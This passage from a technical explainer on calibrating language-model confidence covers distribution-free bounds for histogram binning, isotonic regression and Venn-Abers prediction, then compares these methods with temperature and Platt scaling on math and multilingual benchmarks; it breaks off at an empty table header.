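In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved that a calibrator that gives every score a different output cannot be marginally calibrated for all distributions with an ε that shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem covers temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration because their maps are strictly increasing. They conjecture that the same is true of any parametric map with a continuous output. A useful distribution-free guarantee therefore requires a calibrator with countably many outputs, such as a histogram with B outputs.

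The proof relies on continuous scores practically never repeating. It compares two cases. In the first, every answer has a 50% chance of being right, whatever its score. In the second, the scores come from an extremely long list, and a coin toss has fixed the label for each score in advance, so answers with the same score are either all right or all wrong. A calibration set of ordinary size looks the same in both cases, as a list of different scores with random labels.

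In the second world, the true accuracy at a score equals the label, 0 or 1. A one-to-one calibrator gives each score a different output, so the guarantee requires h(s) to be within ε of the label with probability at least 1 − α. Nothing available to the calibrator distinguishes the two worlds, so h(s) must be within ε of the label equally often in the first world, where the new label is a fresh coin toss. If ε is below 0.5, h(s) cannot be within ε of both 0 and 1, so it is within ε of the label at most half the time. The guarantee therefore fails for any α below 0.5.

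By this argument, ε must be at least 0.5, which a calibrator could achieve by outputting almost exactly 0.5 for every input. Gupta and colleagues state a weaker bound, ε ≥ (0.5 − α)/2, or 0.2 when α = 0.1. Either bound rules out a useful guarantee, since neither falls as n grows.

Binning avoids this problem because many calibration answers share each output. In the second world, about half the scores in a wide bin have the label 1, so the bin's accuracy is close to 0.5. We can see this from the calibration labels.

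The theorem does not apply to a model that states its confidence as a whole percentage, because only 101 scores are possible and they repeat. Temperature scaling still has no distribution-free guarantee for such a model, because fitting one number cannot match 101 unrelated accuracies.

### A bound for uniform-mass bins

Gupta and Ramdas proved conditional calibration for histogram binning with uniform-mass bins. This is difficult to prove because the same answers determine both the bin edges and the accuracies inside the bins. They handle this by leaving out the labels of the answers whose scores serve as edges.

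With the twelve answers and three bins, the edges are the fourth and eighth scores, 0.74 and 0.90. If we know only these two scores, we know that three answers lie below 0.74, three lie between the edges and four lie above 0.90, but not where they lie within those ranges. The three middle answers are therefore like fresh, independent draws from all the answers the model would give with scores between 0.74 and 0.90. Each of their labels is 1 with probability p, the bin's true accuracy. Leaving out the two edge answers changes the outputs from 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75 to 0.33, 0.67 and 0.75.

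Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the average of m independent labels can stray from p:

P(|average − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

The chance that at least one of the B bins strays too far is at most the sum of the chances for the separate bins, a step known as a union bound. Allowing each bin to fail with probability α/B keeps that sum at α or below. Each bin has at least ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 labels, where the brackets mean rounding down. Setting 2 exp(−2mε²) equal to α/B and solving for ε gives

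ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ).

If two bins have the same output, as the upper two did before, the accuracy of answers with that output is an average of the two bins' accuracies. Both accuracies are within ε of the output, so their average is too.

The table gives ε for α = 0.1.

| Labelled answers | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
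| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A user may want at least 80% of the released answers to be right. With 1,000 labelled answers and five bins, releasing only answers with an output of 0.91 or higher achieves this for at least 90% of possible calibration sets. With 100 labelled answers, no output is high enough. For the twelve answers in three bins, ε is 0.83, which is too large to be useful.

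Ordinary histogram binning keeps the edge labels, which adds at most 1/⌊n/B⌋ to the bound. With 1,000 answers and five bins, that is 0.005.

The 2020 paper proved a bound for a version that uses one part of the calibration set to place the edges and another to compute the accuracies. Gupta and Ramdas calculated that this bound requires about 17,500 labelled answers for marginal calibration at (0.1, 0.1) with ten bins. Their own analysis requires about 1,500, or 2,900 for conditional calibration. Marginal calibration needs fewer because it concerns one new answer in one bin, so the proof needs no union bound and uses ln(2/α) instead of ln(2B/α).

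Most of the reduction comes from a tighter proof. On the credit-default data, the split version reached (0.1, 0.1) with about 1,000 cases and the unsplit version with 500. But splitting also made the outputs less accurate. With 1,000 calibration cases, 63% of test cases had an output within 0.05 of the true rate with splitting, compared with 79% without. With 3,000 and 7,000 cases, the marginal bound closely matched the errors of the unsplit version.

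Hoeffding's inequality does not account for labels varying less when accuracy is close to 0 or 1. Gupta and colleagues also give a bound that uses the observed variance in each bin. For one of five bins, with 950 right answers out of 1,000, this bound gives an ε of 0.037, compared with 0.048 from Hoeffding's. With 190 right out of 200, it is slightly worse than Hoeffding's, so it mainly helps accurate models with large calibration sets.

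### Choosing the number of bins from the bound

With one bin, 150 labelled answers are enough for calibration at (0.1, 0.1), but the calibrator then gives every answer the same confidence. Adding bins makes it more informative but raises ε.

Gupta and Ramdas suggest fixing α, usually at 0.1 or 0.2, then plotting ε against B and choosing a compromise by eye. Their examples are 5 bins for 1,000 labelled answers, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. The simple case of the cube-root rule gives 10, 17 and 27. It allows more bins because it minimizes the average error, whereas the bound must hold for the worst bin. With 10 bins and 1,000 labelled answers, the worst-bin bound is 0.16, while the same paper's bound on the expected ECE, √(B/2n), is 0.07.

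The guarantee holds when the number of bins, B, is chosen before looking at the labels. A researcher who tries ten values of B and keeps the one that looks best can restore the guarantee by using α/10 in place of α in the formula for each. For five bins and 1,000 answers, this raises ε only from 0.11 to 0.13.

### Tied scores

The derivation assumes that no two scores are equal, which is false for stated percentages. Gupta and Ramdas remove this assumption by randomizing, for example by adding a random number to every score, including each new one. These numbers are too small to change the order of different scores, but they break ties, so the bound holds as before.

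The drawback is that two answers with the same stated percentage can get different outputs. With 1,000 labelled answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten bins would split the roughly 684 answers stated at 100% among about seven bins, each estimating the same accuracy from about 100 labels. It is better to give 100% its own bin before looking at any labels. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with m = 684, and if there are five bins in total, ε for that output is 0.06.

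The proof of the marginal bound requires every bin to have a different output, so the method adds a tiny random amount to each output. This second, separate randomization has no practical effect on the probabilities users see.

### Guarantees for isotonic regression

The derivation for uniform-mass bins fails for isotonic regression because the labels determine where the blocks begin and end. Rossellini and colleagues use a different derivation, which starts by counting how many distinct outputs isotonic regression can have.

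Each output is a fraction a/b, where b is the number of answers in the block, so outputs with smaller denominators need fewer answers. The outputs 0 and 1 need at least one answer each, 1/2 needs at least two, 1/3 and 2/3 at least three each, and 1/4 and 3/4 at least four each. The first five need at least ten answers in total, and a sixth would raise that to 14. Isotonic regression on twelve labelled answers can therefore have at most five distinct outputs, and the running example reaches this maximum with 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1.

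For large n, isotonic regression fitted to n labelled answers produces at most about 0.88 n^(2/3) distinct outputs, which is 88 for 1,000 answers and 409 for 10,000. The constant can't be smaller, because some sequence of labels reaches the maximum for every n. An earlier bound by Dimitriadis and co-authors had 3 in place of 0.88.

The rest of the proof shows that, with high probability, the calibration set gives nearly the right share of answers and nearly the right share of correct answers for every interval of scores at once, so it doesn't matter which intervals the labels pick out as blocks. Adding up the errors over k blocks gives an ECE bound of order √(k ln n / n). Substituting the largest possible k gives a rate of n^(−1/6) × √(ln n) for every distribution of scores and labels. To the authors' knowledge, this is the first useful distribution-free bound on the ECE of isotonic regression.

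The rate shows that the ECE eventually goes to zero, but it is far too loose to be useful for a real calibration set. With the constants from the proof, α = 0.1, and the maximum number of blocks, the bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 1.5 billion. ECE can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out below that size. Using the number of blocks in the actual fit tightens the bound, but with a million labelled answers and 100 blocks it is still 0.30.

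Rossellini and colleagues think the true rate is faster. Their simulations suggest that random data produce only about n^(1/3) blocks, and they expect the ECE to shrink as n^(−1/3) when accuracy rises with the score. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites a similar result from research on estimating treatment effects, where the squared calibration error shrinks as n^(−2/3). Halving the ECE takes 8 times as many labelled answers at the faster rate and 64 times as many at the slower one, ignoring the logarithm.

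Isotonic regression can have a small ECE and still make large errors in small blocks. Suppose every answer has a 20% chance of being right, regardless of its score. In 20% of calibration sets of any size, the highest-scoring answer is right, so isotonic regression's top output is 1, which is 0.8 too high. It therefore cannot guarantee conditional calibration with α = 0.1 for any ε below 0.8. On the credit-default data, Gupta and Ramdas found that isotonic regression did well on the marginal condition but failed the conditional one.

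### Two probabilities instead of one

Venn-Abers prediction has a guarantee without any ε or α, but it gives two probabilities for each answer. Vovk and Petej (2012) introduced it in *Venn-Abers Predictors* as a modification of isotonic regression. The method adds the new answer to the calibration set with label 0, fits isotonic regression and records the new answer's output, p₀. It then repeats these steps with label 1 to get p₁.

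Suppose a new answer has a score of 0.92. If it is labeled 0, the four answers with scores from 0.88 to 0.93, including the new one, have labels 1, 1, 0, 0, and their block has an output of 0.50. If it is labeled 1, the labels are 1, 1, 1, 0 and the output is 0.75. Plain isotonic regression gives 0.67.

A user who needs a single probability can combine the two as

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

This choice minimizes the worst-case extra log-loss. The loss for p is higher than for p₀ if the answer is wrong, and higher than for p₁ if it is right. The formula makes these two extra losses equal. At 0.92, it gives 0.75/1.25 = 0.60.

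| New score | p₀ | p₁ | Combined | Plain isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.995 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

The combined probability is never exactly 0 or 1, because p₀ always includes one wrong answer and p₁ always includes one right answer. This prevents the infinite log-loss that plain isotonic regression can produce when it outputs 0 or 1.

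The pair depends only on the new answer's score, so isotonic regression need not be fitted twice for every answer. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* shows how to compute the pairs for all possible scores in advance. Each new answer then takes only a quick search through the sorted scores.

The guarantee applies to a probability chosen after the fact, which is p₁ if the new answer is right and p₀ if it is wrong. This probability is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among the answers for which it equals p, a fraction p is right. It comes from the fit that includes the new answer with its true label. That fit is ordinary isotonic regression on n + 1 labelled answers, so each block's output equals its accuracy. Because all the answers are independent draws from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its chance of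 being right, given that its output is p, is therefore p.

The user cannot make this choice between p₀ and p₁ because they don't know the label. The guarantee does not ensure that p₀, p₁ or the combined value is calibrated. It is useful only when p₀ and p₁ are so close that the choice hardly matters. According to *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), the gap between them narrows quickly as the calibration set grows.

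The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the Venn-Abers output as an interval that contains a calibrated prediction. This interval can be much narrower than a confidence interval for the true accuracy, and should not be confused with one. If a fixed bin has 150 right answers out of 200, adding the new answer first as wrong and then as right gives 150/201 and 151/201. These differ by only 0.005, although the bin's accuracy has a standard error of 0.03. The Venn-Abers guarantee averages over all possible calibration sets, so estimates that are too high offset those that are too low. Conditional calibration concerns the one calibration set the researcher has, which is why its ε is so much larger.

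Validity also does not guarantee sharpness. Vovk and Petej point out that a method could ignore the scores and still be valid. On the twelve answers, such a method would give every new answer the same pair of probabilities, 7/13 and 8/13, or about 0.54 and 0.62.

Combining the pair into one number loses the guarantee but seems to work well. Vovk and Petej tested six kinds of classifier on nine public datasets and found that the combined probabilities usually beat plain isotonic regression. Both methods reused the classifier's training data for calibration, so the advantage may be smaller with a separate calibration set. Vovk and Petej still recommend reporting the pair, since a wide gap shows that a few labels could change the result. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel extend the method to numerical outcomes such as insurance claims, and their version might also suit answers that receive partial marks.

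### How much the missing guarantee matters

Temperature and Platt scaling can be accurate without a distribution-free guarantee. If accuracy follows a Platt curve and is near 0.75, fitting the curve's two parameters to 500 labels gives a typical error of about √(2 × 0.1875/500) = 0.027. With the same labels, ten bins have a typical error of 0.061 from noise alone and a guaranteed ε of 0.23. A researcher with 500 labels and good reason to trust the curve would lose accuracy by binning, and the guarantee would be too weak to use.

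The distributions on which one-to-one maps fail are also extreme. Their accuracy jumps between 0 and 1 from one score to the next, so all answers at 0.9312 might be right and all answers at 0.9313 wrong. Language models seem unlikely to behave like this. If accuracy changes smoothly with the score, the two-worlds argument no longer works. However, we can't prove from the labels that accuracy is smooth, and a curve can fail even without such jumps, as temperature scaling does on the four lowest-scoring of the twelve answers.

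Defenders of continuous maps can also question the ECE as a measure. Błasiok and co-authors proposed an alternative in 2023, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the outputs that would make them perfectly calibrated. The earlier map, with outputs spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51, has an ECE of just over 0.5 because all answers with outputs below 0.50 are right and all those with outputs above it are wrong. Changing every output to 0.50 would make the map perfectly calibrated and move the outputs by only 0.005 on average, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.005.

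A related quantity, the smooth calibration error, is the largest average value of

w(p) × (y − p),

where p is the output, y is the label and w is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than p does. The function w looks for ranges of outputs that are consistently too high or too low, but it cannot change sign abruptly between two neighbouring outputs. This restriction makes the error measurable for continuous maps. With m test answers, the estimate is accurate to within a multiple of 1/√m, and the researcher doesn't have to choose any bins. Błasiok and co-authors showed that the smooth calibration error is close to zero exactly when the distance from calibration is.

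As Rossellini and colleagues note, distance from calibration is a weaker requirement than ECE, and the difference matters to anyone who acts on a threshold. In the example above, a user who releases answers with an output above 0.50 releases only wrong ones, even though the distance from calibration is tiny. Conditional calibration rules this out because every output above the threshold is within ε of its true accuracy. Smoothed measures are therefore reasonable for comparing continuous maps, but a fixed release rule is safer with a binned calibrator.

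### What no guarantee covers

All these results assume that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If the mix of questions changes, the accuracy in each bin can change too. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the old accuracy. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound for the case where some questions become more common but the chance of answering each one correctly stays the same. Their method weights each labelled answer by how much more or less common its kind of question has become, and these weights must be known or estimated well. The bound also grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. If the weights range from 0.5 to 2, the ratio is 4, so the bound is 16 times as large, and offsetting this takes 256 times as many labelled answers. The failures on new datasets discussed in the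 comparison with temperature scaling are therefore consistent with these theorems.

The answers must also be independent. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, explain that Hoeffding's inequality fails for pixels in an image because neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label. They replace it with a bound that depends on how strongly the pixels influence each other. Language model calibration sets can have the same problem if they contain rephrasings of one question or several questions about one passage. In the worst case, 1,000 labels on five near-copies of each of 200 questions carry no more information than 200 labels, so with five bins ε is 0.24 instead of 0.11.

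The guarantee does not correct for wrong labels. Suppose that answers in a bin are right 70% of the time, and that the grader accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. The labels then average 0.76, so the output is guaranteed to be close to 0.76. Grading more answers in the same way makes it more certain that the output will be about 0.06 too high.

Finally, a guarantee about a group of answers doesn't extend to a single question, since one bin can mix trivial questions with nearly impossible ones. The impossibility argument for scores also applies to questions. Gupta and colleagues explain that if no question appears twice, a distribution-free interval for the accuracy on an individual question cannot become narrow, however many other questions have labels.

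## How do they compare with temperature and Platt scaling on language model answers?

On language model answers, isotonic regression usually gives a lower ECE than temperature scaling and about the same ECE as Platt scaling. Its advantage over temperature scaling often shrinks or reverses on the Brier score. Only one of the comparisons below includes histogram binning, and none includes BBQ.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, calibrated many kinds of classifier using calibration sets of different sizes. Platt scaling gave better probabilities when labels were scarce, and isotonic regression was as good or better once the calibration set held about 1,000 cases.

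In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with histogram binning, isotonic regression and BBQ, mostly on image classifiers. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on most datasets, even though it fits only one parameter. However, the classifiers had many classes, and the non-parametric methods fitted a separate map for each one. With 100 classes, only about 1% of the labels used to fit each map are positive. A language model's answer is either correct or incorrect, so calibrating its confidence requires only one map and avoids this problem.

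### Isotonic regression against temperature scaling

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on language models. They tested five open models on three sets of math word problems and marked each answer by comparing its final number with the reference. They fitted the calibrators on 7,473 answers for GSM8K, 919 for GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP, and tested them on another 1,319, 400 and 300 respectively. The table shows the ECE of the average answer-token probability before calibration, after isotonic regression and after temperature scaling.

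| Model | GSM8K | GSMHard | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.166 / 0.056 / 0.080 | 0.622 / 0.064 / 0.091 | 0.169 / 0.020 / 0.084 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.218 / 0.074 / 0.104 | 0.725 / 0.027 / 0.105 | 0.175 / 0.036 / 0.044 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.304 / 0.012 / 0.071 | 0.637 / 0.068 / 0.100 | 0.244 / 0.016 / 0.061 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.042 / 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.190 / 0.034 / 0.114 | 0.028 / 0.003 / 0.022 |
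| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.062 / 0.019 / 0.044 | 0.298 / 0.077 / 0.131 | 0.057 / 0.035 / 0.043 |

Isotonic regression has a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 cases, with an average of 0.037 compared with 0.075. Ma and colleagues also tried the geometric mean of the answer-token probabilities, which gives more weight to unlikely tokens. With that score, isotonic regression had the lower ECE in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, where its ECE was 0.065 and that of temperature scaling was 0.045.

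Isotonic regression did better than temperature scaling in this experiment, even though temperature scaling was more flexible here than it is on a single score. Llama-3.1-8B is right on only 35% of GSMHard. If a temperature could only pull scores towards 0.5, the average output would stay at 0.5 or above and the ECE could not fall below 0.15. The ECE fell to 0.091, so the temperature must have acted on the logits of all the tokens the model could have written, which can push an answer's probability well below 0.5.

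Recalibration helps less when the raw score is already well calibrated. Ma and colleagues applied isotonic regression to six scores for each combination of model and benchmark, or 90 cases in all. ECE rose in eight cases, all with a raw ECE of 0.055 or lower. For example, the average token probability over Llama-3.1-8B's whole response, including its reasoning, had an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.054.

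### What a second parameter changes

Platt scaling and isotonic regression performed about equally well on one of the confidence scores Ma and colleagues used. To compute this score, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and divided the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Platt scaling had the lower ECE in eight cases and isotonic regression in six, with one tie. The average ECE was 0.043 for Platt scaling and 0.044 for isotonic regression, and the two methods were within 0.003 of each other in eight cases.

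Isotonic regression did almost as well on the true/false check as on answer tokens (0.044 against 0.037), while the parametric method improved from 0.075 on answer tokens to 0.043 on the true/false check. This suggests that much of isotonic regression's lead over temperature scaling came from temperature scaling having only one parameter. The evidence is indirect because the two comparisons use different confidence scores. Applying Platt scaling to the average answer-token probability would answer the question directly, but Ma and colleagues did not try it.

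Platt scaling's second parameter, b, should matter because fitting it by log-loss makes the average output on the calibration set exactly equal to the accuracy there. Isotonic regression has the same property, since each block's output is its accuracy. Temperature scaling does not, and the ECE is always at least as large as the gap between the average output and the accuracy.

On the twelve labelled answers, the temperature that minimizes log-loss is about 2.6. It lowers the average confidence from 0.82 to 0.67, which is still well above the accuracy of 0.58. The Brier score is 0.215 with temperature scaling, 0.189 with Platt scaling and 0.153 with isotonic regression. The isotonic score is the least trustworthy because it partly reflects overfitting.

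Platt scaling can also achieve a low ECE by giving nearly every answer the same probability. For DeepSeek-R1-8B's true/false check on SVAMP, the fitted slope was 0.022 and the intercept 0.83, so a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.70 and a raw score of 0.999 becomes 0.73. The model is right on 73% of SVAMP, so nearly every answer gets roughly the average accuracy, and the ECE is 0.013. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, the slope was negative (−0.30), so the estimated probability of being correct falls as the model's confidence in "true" rises. Isotonic regression cannot produce this decline, yet both methods had an ECE of 0.032 there.

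The true/false check also produced the clearest failure of isotonic regression. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.076, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.044. Overfitting is an unlikely cause with 7,473 labels. For the same model and benchmark, all five scores based on token probabilities, including the true/false check, had an ECE between 0.074 and 0.076 after isotonic regression. They would agree this closely if the model's accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points between the calibration and test questions, because isotonic regression reproduces the calibration accuracy whatever score it starts from. The calibration questions are GSM8K's public training set, which the model may have seen before. But this explanation is incomplete, because the same shift should have affected Platt scaling too.

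### Does the ECE favour one method?

The binning used to compute ECE probably doesn't explain isotonic regression's lead. Ma and colleagues used ten bins, which tend to understate the error of continuous maps and so would make temperature scaling look better than it is. A bin can also average several isotonic steps together, but isotonic regression has fewer distinct outputs to average. The ECE of the raw scores hardly changed with 20 or 30 bins.

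Test-set size matters more, because noise in the test labels raises the measured ECE. With 400 test answers, as for GSMHard, a perfect map has an expected ECE of about 0.05 if its outputs spread evenly over ten bins and about 0.02 if they all fall in one bin near 0.5. Isotonic regression's 0.064 for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore close to what a perfect map might score. The gap between 0.05 and 0.02 also means that measured ECE slightly favours maps whose outputs vary little.

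Ma and colleagues resampled their test answers with replacement to get 95% intervals. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the interval was 0.036 to 0.110 for isotonic regression and 0.062 to 0.141 for temperature scaling. The intervals overlap for three of the five models on that benchmark. Although no single case is decisive, isotonic regression did better in all 15.

However, those 15 cases are not independent, because all five models answered the same questions and GSMHard is a harder version of GSM8K. The result is good evidence about short math problems with numerical answers, but weaker evidence about free text or factual questions.

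### The Brier score gives a different ranking

On the Brier score, which also reflects sharpness, the lead of isotonic regression is much less clear.

Ma and colleagues report Brier scores for two models, with each calibrator fitted and evaluated on the same benchmark. On GSM8K, temperature scaling and isotonic regression give the same Brier score, 0.134 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.059 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On GSMHard, temperature scaling gives Qwen a lower Brier score than isotonic regression (0.210 against 0.217) but a higher ECE (0.131 against 0.077).

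Neither method extracts much information from these scores. Using the test accuracy as the confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.145 for Llama on GSM8K, 0.058 for Qwen on GSM8K and 0.210 for Qwen on GSMHard. Only the Llama result has a lower Brier score than this constant baseline. The large drop in ECE for Qwen comes mostly from correcting the overall level of confidence, and the recalibrated scores do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

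In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two calibrators on multiple-choice questions in many languages, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. They tested LLaMA3 and Aya on two human-translated benchmarks, MMMLU and a subset of Belebele. MMMLU covers school and professional subjects in 15 languages, and Belebele tests reading comprehension. The calibration and test answers together numbered about 30,000 for MMMLU and 24,000 for Belebele. All results are averages over languages.

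The first four rows of the table use one map for all languages. The last four use a separate map for each language, and the score is averaged over several of the model's inner layers that were chosen for that language.

| Model, benchmark and map | ECE, temperature | ECE, isotonic | Brier, temperature | Brier, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, MMMLU, one map | 0.2335 | 0.2023 | 0.2259 | 0.2255 |
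| Aya, MMMLU, one map | 0.1540 | 0.0915 | 0.2376 | 0.2202 |
| LLaMA3, Belebele, one map | 0.1763 | 0.1109 | 0.2039 | 0.1907 |
| Aya, Belebele, one map | 0.1066 | 0.0833 | 0.1719 | 0.1644 |
| LLaMA3, MMMLU, map per language | 0.0434 | 0.0309 | 0.1973 | 0.2051 |
| Aya, MMMLU, map per language | 0.0488 | 0.0345 | 0.2187 | 0.2146 |
| LLaMA3, Belebele, map per language | 0.0605 | 0.0579 | 0.1447 | 0.1453 |
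| Aya, Belebele, map per language | 0.0546 | 0.0480 | 0.1636 | 0.1673 |

Isotonic regression has a lower ECE than temperature scaling in every row. It also has a lower Brier score when one map is used for all languages, but temperature scaling has the lower Brier score in three of the four rows with a map per language. A map with a lower calibration error can only have a higher Brier score if it has lost sharpness, and the AUROC also suggests this, since isotonic regression's was at most 0.006 below temperature scaling's with one map but 0.013 to 0.043 below with a map per language.

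The likely reason is the smaller calibration sets. If Zhou and colleagues split MMMLU evenly, each language has about 1,000 calibration answers, compared with 15,000 for the single map. With fewer labels, isotonic regression produces fewer, wider blocks, which give the same confidence to answers that the raw score had ranked correctly. Fitting each language separately does not always hurt, though. On the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B, isotonic regression fitted to each language of MMMLU had both the lower ECE (0.028 against 0.049) and the lower Brier score (0.154 against 0.156).

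In several of these rows, the choice of confidence score mattered more than the choice of calibrator. For LLaMA3 on MMMLU, the better of the two calibrators lowered the Brier score only from 0.230 to 0.226. Taking the confidence score from inner layers suited to each language gave a Brier score of 0.205 before any recalibration.

Neither comparison uses log-loss, which could produce yet another ranking. Isotonic regression can output exactly 0 or 1, which can make its log-loss infinite. A fair comparison would first correct the end blocks, and its result would depend partly on the correction.

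### How many labels, and how many mistakes

Ma and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set for Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token scores. Calibrating on only fifty labelled answers substantially lowered the ECE on all three benchmarks. This is consistent with the older advice to wait for 1,000 labels, which concerns when isotonic regression catches up with Platt scaling. Catching up is much harder than improving on a badly overconfident raw score.

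GSMHard needed fewer labels than GSM8K or SVAMP. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a random sample from an accurate model contains mostly correct, confident answers, so it gives little information about how often confident answers are wrong. On average, 50 labelled answers contain about 32 mistakes at 35% accuracy but only 2.5 at 95% accuracy, where 8% of such samples contain none.

A calibration sample without mistakes is a problem for all four methods. Histogram binning and isotonic regression output 1 for every answer. Temperature scaling does the same if all the scores exceed 0.5, because the log-loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. Platt scaling does too, unless the researcher softens the labels.

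The size of the original error matters as well. Suppose that a calibrator simply gives every answer the accuracy observed among 50 labels.

| Case | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Typical error with 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.054 |
| A model that always states 100% | 95% | 0.050 | 0.031 |

The typical error is largest on the hardest benchmark, but it is only about a ninth of the raw ECE there, compared with more than half for the model that is 95% accurate. Harder benchmarks seem to need fewer labels mainly because there is more overconfidence to remove, even though each accuracy estimate is noisier.

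It may be more useful to decide how many mistakes to collect than how many answers to label. Collecting 20 mistakes takes about 31 labelled answers at 35% accuracy, 400 at 95% and 2,000 at 99%. Even 20 mistakes are too few for a non-parametric calibrator, which has to estimate how the error rate changes across the score range.

Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the difficult or incorrect examples. This would save labels, but it changes the proportion of mistakes, so the outputs need correcting. If half of the sampled answers are wrong but only 5% of all answers are, the odds of being right must be multiplied by 19. A bin where half of the sampled answers are right then gets an output of 0.95 instead of 0.50. Histogram binning with fixed bin edges doesn't need this correction if the answers to label are chosen by score alone, because each bin's accuracy stays the same.

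Khan and Misri (2026) compared four methods at several calibration set sizes in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. Their model, Laya, reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They divided 1,065 synthetic questions into four groups by question type and number of options, fitted a calibrator to each group, and averaged the ECE over the groups. Before calibration, the average was 0.143. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.089 with ten labels per group and to 0.073 with nearly all the labels.

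The other methods needed more labels to reach a similarly low ECE: roughly 20 per group for Platt scaling, 40 for histogram binning and 80 for isotonic regression. The methods that estimate more quantities needed more labels. With 320 per group, the largest size, Platt scaling had the lowest ECE of the four.

The ranking of the calibrators is more reliable than the exact numbers. Only one of the four groups has more than 320 questions, and two have fewer than 100. Another language model wrote the questions and labels, and Laya is a small text encoder that selects options rather than writing answers. Khan and Misri also calculate that the 95th percentile of ECE for a perfectly calibrated model would be about 0.05 by chance in the group of 681 questions and 0.20 in the group of 25, which is larger than most differences between calibrators. They note that smooth functions also beat binning in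 *CalArena*, across about 2,000 experiments on tables and images.

### Studies that test only one kind of calibrator

Some studies of language models support one kind of calibrator without comparing it with the other. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models, before they answered a question, how likely they were to get it right. The target was each model's capability on the question, defined as the fraction of 100 attempts it answered correctly. They collected both the probability the model stated and, separately, the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether it could answer correctly.

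Isotonic regression, applied to both scores on seven datasets, lowered the mean squared error against the capability in 41 of 42 cases. The datasets had 348 to 12,000 questions for fitting and 90 to 1,319 for testing. The exception was gpt-oss-20b's stated probability on MATH-500, where the error rose from 0.0186 to 0.0216. The model answers about 96% of those questions correctly, and its raw score was already very good.

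The largest improvements show little about the shape of the map. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B is right only 3.1% of the time, and isotonic regression lowered the error of its stated probability from 0.467 to 0.027. But outputting 0.031 for every question would have given an error of at most 0.030, so almost any calibrator that can lower the average probability far enough would have achieved most of this gain. Platt scaling could have lowered it that far, but temperature scaling applied to the stated probability could not.

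Yang and colleagues also trained linear probes, which estimate the capability from a model's internal activations. On TriviaQA, the probe for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had an error of 0.110, compared with 0.184 for the stated probability after isotonic regression, so using a better score again reduced error more than recalibrating a poor one.

A study of entity matching provides the opposite case, since it tested parametric scaling but no non-parametric method. Entity matching means deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing, such as the same product in two shops. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on six datasets. They chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on validation sets of 109 to 22,533 pairs.

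Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on all six test sets, by up to 24%. But the ECE before scaling was only 0.004 to 0.055, so the absolute improvements were small, ranging from 0.0005 to 0.013. On three datasets, the root-mean-square calibration error, which gives more weight to large gaps, rose slightly. On the product data, for example, it rose from 0.056 to 0.063 while the ECE fell from 0.019 to 0.015. Choosing the temperature by ECE probably contributed to this, because ECE gives little weight to sparsely filled bins.

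These datasets also show why enough labels for one method may be too few for another. The smallest validation set has 109 pairs, about 30 of them matches. That can be enough to choose one temperature, but isotonic regression would have to estimate several blocks from the same pairs, most of which have scores very close to 0 or 1.

### Moving a map to another model or benchmark

A calibrator can work well on new answers from the same source and fail on a different benchmark or model. Ma and colleagues fitted maps to the average answer-token probability of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then applied them elsewhere without refitting. The table shows the change in ECE relative to the new uncalibrated scores, so negative numbers are improvements.

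| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
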